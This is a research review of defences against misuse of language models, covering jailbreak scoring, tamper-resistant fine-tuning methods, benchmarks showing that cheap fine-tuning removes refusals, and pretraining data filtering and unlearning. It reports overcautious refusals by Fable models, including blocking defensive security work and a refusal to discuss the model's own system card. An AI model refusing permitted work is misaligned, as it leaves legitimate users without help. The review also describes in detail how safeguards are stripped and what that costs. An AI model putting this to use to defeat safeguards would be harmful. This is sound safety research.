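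0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival scale from 0 to 10. It gives 40 per cent of the weight to how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, 30 per cent to how many subjects it works for, and 30 per cent to how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on one model out of ten, from one developer out of five, would score 6.65. That score seems too low if the model is the only one that can break into a bank. 0DIN's scale is more useful for spotting weaknesses shared across the industry, which the four criteria above do not measure.

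### The burden on defenders and researchers

Classifiers restrict honest specialists far more than the general public. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a security tester may be blocked far more often than a novelist, who may never be blocked at all. Some false alarms are obvious errors, such as Fable 5's refusal to discuss its own system card.

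The blogger thezvi replies in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's realistic alternative was to wait for more precise classifiers, not to release Fable 5 unrestricted. Waiting would have meant that everyone used the weaker Opus model all of the time instead of 5 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for releasing a model with a wide margin, but a much weaker one for keeping the margin wide once the developer has had time to improve the classifiers.

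A developer can reduce the burden by basing its restrictions on differences between what defenders and attackers do. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This rule helps defenders more than a ban on the whole subject would, but it also blocks people with good reasons to examine a compiled program. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

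Vetted access is the usual answer for work that remains blocked. It suits established security firms and laboratories, but works less well for people who can't document what they do, such as volunteers who look for flaws in their spare time.

Besides the classifiers that protect the public from criminals, Fable 5 has classifiers for attempts to distil the model and for work on building rival leading models. Anthropic justifies the second kind by the danger of speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards, and says the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected. But the classifiers also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't easily check which work they affect.

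### What publication removes

If the weights become public, the classifiers, the host's monitoring and the switch to a weaker model no longer apply. Only the trained refusals remain, and a user can cheaply remove them by fine-tuning, so anyone who obtained Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5.

But hosting alone doesn't guarantee better protection. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took far less time to attack than well-defended hosted ones, but about as long as hosted models whose developers had invested little in safeguards.

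## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually remove its refusals, and some people do so by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that ten harmful examples and 20 cents were enough to remove them. They also fine-tuned the same two models, gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-Chat, on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers, without harmful intent, and then sent 330 harmful requests. After training on one of these datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 31.8 per cent of the requests, up from 5.5 per cent, and Llama-2-Chat did so for 16.1 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent.

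Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Either way, a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for teenagers could weaken its refusals without noticing.

A company that hosts a model can limit the damage from fine-tuning by mixing refusals into the customer's training data. Adding 1,000 refusals reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. But nobody can make the users of an open-weight model do this, so its developer has to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives later changes to the weights.

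### Two measures of the attacker's advantage

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues set the goal of making a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well starting from a model with random weights. They called this "task blocking" and defined two measures of how far a model falls short of the goal.

The first measure is the data advantage, for an attacker who has few examples of the harmful task:

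A_data = max M( f(θ, Dₙ) ) − max M( f(θ₀, Dₙ) )

Here θ is the released model's weights, θ₀ is the blank model's weights, and Dₙ is a set of n examples. The function f is a way of fine-tuning a model on those examples, and M measures how well the fine-tuned model performs the harmful task. Each maximum is over all the fine-tuning methods the attacker has the resources to try.

The second measure is the compute advantage, for an attacker with plenty of examples:

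A_compute = C(θ₀, p) − C(θ, p)

C is the amount of computing needed to reach performance p from the given starting weights. Blocking succeeds completely when both advantages are zero or less.

Suppose an attacker wants a program that identifies members of a persecuted religion from their writing. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Ordinary model | Blocked model | Blank model |
|---|---|---|---|
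| Accuracy after training on 100 examples | 85% | 61% | 60% |
| Data advantage | 25 points | 1 point | – |
| Computing time to reach 80% accuracy with unlimited examples | 10 hours | 850 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Compute advantage | 990 hours | 150 hours | – |

The blocked model gives an attacker with 100 examples almost nothing. An attacker with unlimited examples still saves 150 hours by starting from it.

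The compute measure makes more sense for a small classifier like this one than for a chatbot. If training a language model from scratch costs $100 million and removing its refusals costs $100, a defence that made removal a thousand times more expensive would raise its cost to only $100,000, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of training from scratch, so an attacker would still choose removal. Later researchers have mostly dropped the comparison with a model trained from scratch and instead measure how harmful a model becomes after a given amount of fine-tuning.

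### Training against an imitated attacker

The method that Henderson and colleagues proposed is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). It has an inner loop, which imitates an attacker, inside an outer loop, which changes the model so that the attack works badly:

1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.
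2. It measures the copy's error on other harmful examples after each step.
3. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original model's weights to make those errors larger, and also to keep the model's own error on a permitted task small.
4. It discards the copy and starts again from the adjusted model.

The outer loop makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ℓ(θ) − (1/K) Σ h(θₖ)

ℓ(θ) is the model's error on the permitted task, θₖ is the copy's weights after k steps of the imitated attack, and h(θₖ) is the copy's error on the harmful task at that point. The sum runs over the K steps. Suppose K is 3, the permitted error is 0.40, and the copy's harmful errors are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so the attack is working. L is then 0.40 − 0.50, or −0.10. If a change to the weights raises all three harmful errors to 0.69, the error of a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and the permitted error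 only to 0.42, L falls to −0.27. Training therefore favours that change.

A model can score badly on yes-or-no questions by always giving the wrong answer, but an attacker could then reverse its answers. The researchers let the simulated attacker do this, so always answering wrongly gave the model no advantage.

The researchers tested the method on a very small version of BERT, an early language model from Google, using professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify each person's profession, and the task to block was to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with no prior training could learn to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples.

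After 50,000 steps of MLAC, the researchers attacked the model. Each simulated attacker had a limited number of biographies and 50 trials to find the best way of fine-tuning. The attackers could also check their settings against the full set of test biographies, which a real attacker with little data could not do. The researchers repeated the search six times with different data. However many biographies they had, the attackers did almost no better than if they had started from a blank model. The blocked model still identified professions well.

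A simpler method, adversarial censoring, had no visible effect on the attackers. It removes information about gender that someone could read directly from the model's internal activity, but doesn't account for what further training could recover. It is equivalent to MLAC without the inner loop and the correction for reversed answers, so MLAC's advantage seems to come from imitating the attack. Sixteen steps of imitation were enough, although the attackers could train for up to 1,000 steps.

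This was a promising result for a small test, but the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, which may itself be dangerous. The researchers also trained the model directly on professions, so the experiment did not show that honest users could still adapt it to tasks nobody had planned for, which is why most people download a foundation model.

### From biographies to chatbots

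Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion weights. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of biological weapons, and then trains the safeguard to withstand simulated attacks.

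To build TAR, the researchers had to change MLAC in two ways. MLAC works out how each adjustment to the original weights would alter the whole imitated attack, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, an approximation that needs much less computation. The researchers also found that when they maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps and then let it fall. They therefore trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in dangerous text, and the model eventually stayed uncertain for all 64 steps of the imitated attack. A separate part of the training objective preserved the model's other abilities.

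Researchers tested TAR by fine-tuning the protected models in up to 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps, and then asking them multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Score on other subjects, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
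| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

No earlier method resisted the attacks nearly as well. Even with the best of them, the model's biology score went back up to 61.3 per cent after the attacks. But TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by almost 11 points on average, a large loss for honest users. It was also much less successful at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

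Another method, *Representation Noising* (RepNoise, 2024), makes a model's internal activity on harmful material resemble random noise, which leaves less useful information for harmful fine-tuning to draw on. In its creators' tests, a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### Thousands of steps in-house, hundreds outside

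Both methods did worse when other people tested them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported their tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models and code that the two teams had released, and only the kinds of attack that the teams said their methods could resist. Peter Henderson, who led the 2023 review, was one of the testers.

The testers repeated the original attack on RepNoise but put the training examples in a random order. In two of the settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as one with no protection. Random variation between runs also defeated TAR, which its creators had said could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Results also changed when the testers ran the same attack with different software, slightly altered the training schedule, or reworded the test questions.

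These changes matter because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. A defence can therefore have a reassuring published average over many attacks and still be useless against a patient attacker. A defence's designers also choose which attacks to report, and tend to fix the weaknesses those attacks reveal. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested TAR against many attacks not used in its training, which is good practice, but they could not anticipate every variation.

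According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A step can use one example or dozens, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but this does not explain the whole gap.

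### TamperBench

Until recently, each team tested its defence in its own way, so nobody could compare the defences properly. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, tested with the weights their creators had published.

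Of the nine kinds of tampering, two imitate the way honest users adapt a model to their own purposes, six fine-tune the model on harmful material, and one interferes with its internal activity as it runs. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering, for a total of 7,560 trials.

The testers scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted a trial only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that began at 45 per cent had to keep at least 40.5 per cent. Without this limit, the search would have favoured some models that complied with harmful requests but had become too confused to give useful answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, could fall from 59 to 18 per cent on the general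 test.

Every model, including all five with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. An attacker's choice among the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning made little difference, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Even the two kinds of benign fine-tuning made models more harmful.

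TAR did best of the five defences, reducing the worst score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, it lowered the model's score on the general test from about 45 to about 18 per cent, mostly because the model gave wrong answers and partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. Few people would want to use such a model, whether for legitimate or criminal purposes. CRL, another of the defences, kept the model's abilities but reduced the worst score only to 0.87.

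Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Most made hardly any difference. Two defences nearly destroyed the Llama models' general abilities, and attackers could still make those models comply with harmful requests. TAR lowered the average score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Larger models do not seem to be safer. In a smaller set of trials, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, about the same as or higher than the scores of the eight-billion-parameter versions. Ordinary safety training also had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. The fully trained Qwen3 models were somewhat harder to corrupt than their base models, while the fully trained Llama models were somewhat easier, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

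The harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, but a convincing answer about a nerve agent may be wrong. The results show that tampering reliably removes refusals, but they are weaker evidence of how much the altered models would help with a weapon. TamperBench also concentrated on defences that make a model refuse, and left out models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data.

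### Why the protection wears off

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation in *A Few Steps Further*. They examined fifteen defences, including MLAC, TAR and RepNoise, and found four basic designs. Each design relies on an assumption about the attacker that the attacker is free to violate.

| Design | What the defensive training does | Examples | When the protection can fail |
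|---|---|---|---|
| Stable refusals | Keeps the model refusing when its weights or internal activity change slightly | Vaccine, VAA | Fine-tuning makes larger changes |
| Scrambled information | Turns internal activity on harmful material into noise | RepNoise | Training builds a new way to represent the material |
| Imitated attack | Makes the model resist, or break down, after a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack is longer or different |
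| Linked abilities | Makes learning harmful behaviour damage general ability | SEAM, SDD | Training breaks the link |

The developer has to finish the defence before releasing the model, after which an attacker can choose how long to fine-tune it. The developer could simulate a longer attack while building the defence, but the attacker can always train for even longer.

To test this explanation, they applied six defences to each of four models with seven or eight billion weights, and ran three versions of the same attack on every combination. They ran each attack for three full passes through its training data and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise about as early as it did in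 undefended models.

The defences made almost no difference under the most aggressive attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

The clearest exception was VAA on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. That version of Zephyr was also much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.43 on tests of general ability against 0.66 for the undefended model. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, the most aggressive attack made the model moderately harmful but cut its general ability from 0.46 to 0.26. An attacker might regard that as a failure, so measuring only harmfulness can understate what a defence achieves.

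The experiment used one set of harmful data and ran each version of the attack only once. None of the six defences used the scrambling design, and TAR was not among them. Still, an increase in all 72 cases is hard to explain by chance. The result also supports measuring safety throughout fine-tuning, as the testing framework *TamperTest* does, instead of only before and after.

The obvious improvement is to imitate longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method, PATCHER, that makes this affordable. TAR simulates new attacks for every adjustment to the model. PATCHER simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights (δ), and uses it for many adjustments in a row. Its training objective is:

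L = α S(θ + δ) + (1 − α) S(θ)

S is the model's error in producing safe answers, θ is its weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe as released.

PATCHER's mathematical analysis also helps explain why earlier defences fail. A defence that trains against an imitation attack can only estimate which adjustments would make the model safest after a real one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the upper limit on the relative error of that estimate includes a term proportional to T − t, where T is the number of steps in the real attack and t is the number in the imitation. With t at 64, this term is about 15 times as large for a 1,000-step attack as for a 128-step attack. Raising t reduces the term, but the attacker chooses T after the developer has fixed t.

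PATCHER's results depend heavily on the attacker's data. The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion weights complied with one set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

| Defence | First collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

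The paper's summary gives the reduction for the first collection, which is about two-thirds. The reduction for the third is only about 6 per cent. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all three cases, but PATCHER's creators ran the comparison and had reason to tune their own method more carefully. Outside testers will probably find weaknesses in PATCHER too.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even removing harmful information from the weights altogether does not guarantee tamper resistance. It defines a guarantee relative to a stated family of attacks, and the guarantee must hold for every attack in that family. Nobody can list all the attacks people might invent after a model's release.

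### Whether a modest increase in cost is worth having

A defence that only delays an attacker could be useful if the delay were expensive, but fine-tuning is currently cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts 10,000 steps on a fairly small model at about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, overcoming a defence that lasts 300 steps would cost the attacker about $6.

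Fine-tuning larger models would cost more. If the price of a step rises in proportion to a model's size, the same 300 steps would cost $600 on a model a hundred times as large, and 10,000 steps would cost $20,000. That would deter many lone criminals, though not an organised group. But the number of steps needed may also rise or fall with size, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of this. Developers would need such a study before relying on tamper resistance for their largest models.

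Even if removing a model's safeguards cost $20,000, only the first person would have to pay if they then shared the stripped model, because others could use it for almost nothing. People have already published thousands of open-weight language models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and anyone can download one without knowing how to fine-tune. Hosting sites can remove such copies but struggle to find them among so many models. Making the attack more expensive therefore mainly delays the first public copy, perhaps by days or weeks, and does little to deter individual criminals. An attacker can also avoid the cost by using an older, unprotected model of similar ability.

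The case for tamper resistance is much better where nobody is trying to defeat it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes a safety regime, in which the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. It finds that existing methods of resisting training fail under systematic tests, but slowing harmful learning can still be desirable in the safety regime. A company that accidentally includes some harmful text in its training data will not run 40 trials to find the most damaging settings.

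TamperBench provides some evidence for this. It tested defences tuned to resist a much weaker attack, in which only a little of the training data was harmful. Against this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The same tuned defences did almost nothing against the full-strength attack. Developers may also want such protection for legal reasons. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer whose model is easy to turn to serious harm may be failing to take reasonable care under American law.

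A safeguard's benefit has to be weighed against the damage it does to the model. Losing a point or two on general tests would be acceptable in return for fewer accidents, but losing more than half the score, as TamperBench found with TAR, would not. Honest users would choose a competitor's unprotected model instead. A defence could also make legitimate fine-tuning harder, particularly in biology or computer security.

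Safeguards can also create false confidence if officials or developers treat them as a reason to publish a model they would otherwise withhold. Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers claim protection only against a precisely described attacker, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. Rating models in a similar way would be more honest than calling them tamper-resistant without qualification. But a 15-minute delay is useful for a safe because an alarm can bring the police in that time, whereas nobody will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

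A developer should assume that someone will remove a model's refusals, and should test what the model can do without them before publishing it. Such a test requires little more than the inexpensive fine-tuning an attacker would use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

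## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, leaving the dangerous knowledge in its weights available to users. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If someone asks such a model how to make a virus more transmissible, it may comply, but its answer will probably be wrong. The attacker would then have to find suitable texts and train the model further on them.

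### Screening the documents

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

The researchers designed the filter to remove text on the subjects of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose topics include dual-use virology and the genetic modification of viruses. They used these subjects as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

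The filter had two stages. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple text search then passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, which cleared about 92 per cent of the documents for the main phase of training. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, selected which of the rest to remove. Because it processed so few documents, it used only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

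The classifier removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. From a dataset containing 1,000 hazardous documents, it would therefore remove 980 of them and about 1,250 harmless ones.

The strictest version of the filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so a smaller amount of training text cannot explain any shortfall in the filtered models' performance.

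Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, because the form of the options can give away the answer. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures which answer it assigns the highest probability.

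The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the original test. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the version without visible options, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions. Outside biology, the researchers found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the collection of documents that had supplied the list of terms. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, so a company that adapts one for ordinary work is unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

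Ten thousand training steps is a lot for a defence to withstand, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could run them for about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a small amount, but argue that the training material would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous texts would take more expertise to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but it is unclear how good the texts would have to be. If the first attacker shared the retrained model, others could use it without needing the texts, as with models whose refusals have been stripped out.

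Filtering gives no protection when the attacker supplies the facts. The researchers tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is a minor weakness if a person has to find the right paper, because that person could read it themselves. It is more worrying if the model can search the web and combine information from dozens of papers by itself.

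The researchers also trained models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to supply. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

These were small models that had not been trained as chatbots. The list of terms, the attack and the test came from the same benchmark project, so the filter closely matched what the researchers measured. A developer worried about a real weapon has no benchmark that shows exactly which knowledge to filter out.

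### Later experiments

Later work mostly confirms that filtering is selective, and suggests that it has a greater effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and hid individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. An article about indoor farming that mentioned a few diseases would lose only those words.

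Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computing power. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

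Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a virus. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins than the smaller ones did, but kept nearly all of their ability on other proteins.

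Fine-tuning on the proteins left out of training almost entirely restored the lost ability. Full recovery cost about $15 of computing time for a model with 650 million weights and between $47 and $79 for the largest model. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger than that would need roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which an organised group could afford. In the 650-million-weight model, restoring performance on the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts cost less than half as much as restoring it on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

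Someone attacking a protein model can also easily find training material, because most of the relevant sequences are public. This removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues relied on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sequences.

Filtering training data has sometimes failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and another in which it did not work for narrow scientific topics. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to tell whether the method itself failed or was poorly carried out.

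### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the method to a much larger model and a different danger. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights, it found that the training included material on hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this material was in the text for the middle phase of training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general coding material.

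On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version that had kept the material and 33 per cent for its predecessor. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still completes about four tasks in five, which will matter more to an attacker.

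The Indian Express reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. The company could therefore still publish a very capable model as long as a better one existed somewhere. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had found the earlier Kimi K3 well behind the best American models, so a small reduction in hacking ability may have been enough to meet the aim, though it would not keep a useful hacking tool from criminals.

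### Rare facts and general skills

The effect was most likely small because skill at attacking software grows out of skill at writing it. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely and work out what happens when the input is not what the programmer expected, as it would when debugging. Even without the hacking material, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, and better general coding is the obvious explanation.

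Much of the biology in WMDP-Bio consists of particular facts, such as which mutations appeared in a certain experiment. A model can't infer these from general knowledge of cells, so it has to be trained on one of the few papers that report them, and a filter can remove those papers. Results from the protein models support this explanation. When Maiwald and colleagues left out some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models could not make up for the missing data by generalising from the others.

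O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies. Filters against toxic language have not reliably made models safer, perhaps because insulting someone takes no special information. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

The contrast between biology and hacking has exceptions. Working out why a laboratory culture has died takes general reasoning, and attacking a power station may depend on obscure details of its control equipment. Filtering training data might therefore do more to prevent attacks on specialised industrial systems than on web browsers, whose code is public.

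It is also easier to teach a model hacking again than biology. A computer shows within seconds whether an attack on a program has worked, so a developer can generate practice tasks and mark them automatically. Checking an answer in biology is slower because someone has to do the experiment. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people added hacking skills to existing open-weight models by training them further on material such as known flaws and security competitions.

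Moonshot's comparison may understate the effect of filtering for two reasons. Moonshot seems to have removed material only from the later phases of training, so the model may have been trained on plenty of hacking material in the first phase. The test may also have been too easy to separate two strong models, and a harder one could show a wider gap. Neither reason would explain the jump from 33 to 81 per cent.

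### Losses for defenders

A filter takes an ability away from everyone who uses the model, including people who need it for defence. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, especially older systems that get little attention. Those organisations need the same skill that Moonshot tried to reduce.

Rathi and Radford suggest making two versions of a closed model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for trusted users. The developer could make the full version by adding the missing material to the filtered one, at a fairly low cost, instead of training it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose an alternative that exploits the weakness they found. A host could run only a filtered model and give it access to a database of hazardous knowledge when the user is trusted.

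Both proposals would work for a company that hosts its models, but they offer much less to people who rely on open-weight models. That is probably acceptable for biology, because few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and most of them work for institutions. By Moonshot's figures, it is a poor trade-off for hacking, because the filter weakened defenders' tools but left attackers with most of what they wanted.

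Another worry is that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with hidden medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. It could apparently recognise medicine as unfamiliar. A model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

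### Deciding before training

A developer has to choose what to filter before it knows what the model will be able to do. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to repeat the whole training run, whereas it could fix a gap in a classifier by retraining only the classifier.

Trials on small models reduce this risk. Rathi and Radford found that the effects of filtering changed predictably with model size, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter misses. Developers also can't use small models to test for an ability that appears only in large ones.

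Shilov and colleagues' method lets developers wait until after training to decide whether a model should keep hazardous knowledge. It reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Training on documents labelled hazardous adjusts only that part. During training on documents labelled harmless, that part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer can also keep a complete copy for trusted users, so a single training run produces both versions.

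This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because unlabelled hazardous documents still mostly change the reserved part. In a test on Wikipedia with a 254-million-weight model, it removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It needed about 6 per cent more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge.

The developer still has to reserve the space before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few of many small networks, called experts, for each token. The developer trains the model further so that hazardous text changes only a chosen group of experts and ordinary text changes only the others. The developer can then delete the chosen group. If this works on the largest models, it would answer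 much of the objection that developers must plan before training.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, so the developer can decide late and doesn't have to train the model again. A standard method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random values while keeping it steady on other text. Unlearning can look better than filtering the training data before anyone tampers with the model, but the knowledge comes back faster. In Shilov and colleagues' test, fine-tuning restored biology knowledge after 13 million tokens with RMU and after 85 to 92 million with filtering.

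In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a kind of unlearning that runs throughout training. They filtered out medical documents, but every 50 steps they used some of those documents to adjust the weights so that the model got worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match an unfiltered one. The settings were slightly different for the largest model.

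| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, but slightly reduced its general ability. Adding RMU at the end made retraining only 1.5 times as hard.

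The token counts are tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 300 research papers. They are also far below the 85 million that Shilov and colleagues needed to undo filtering in a smaller model. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning much medicine. The ratios between methods within one experiment are therefore more informative than the counts themselves.

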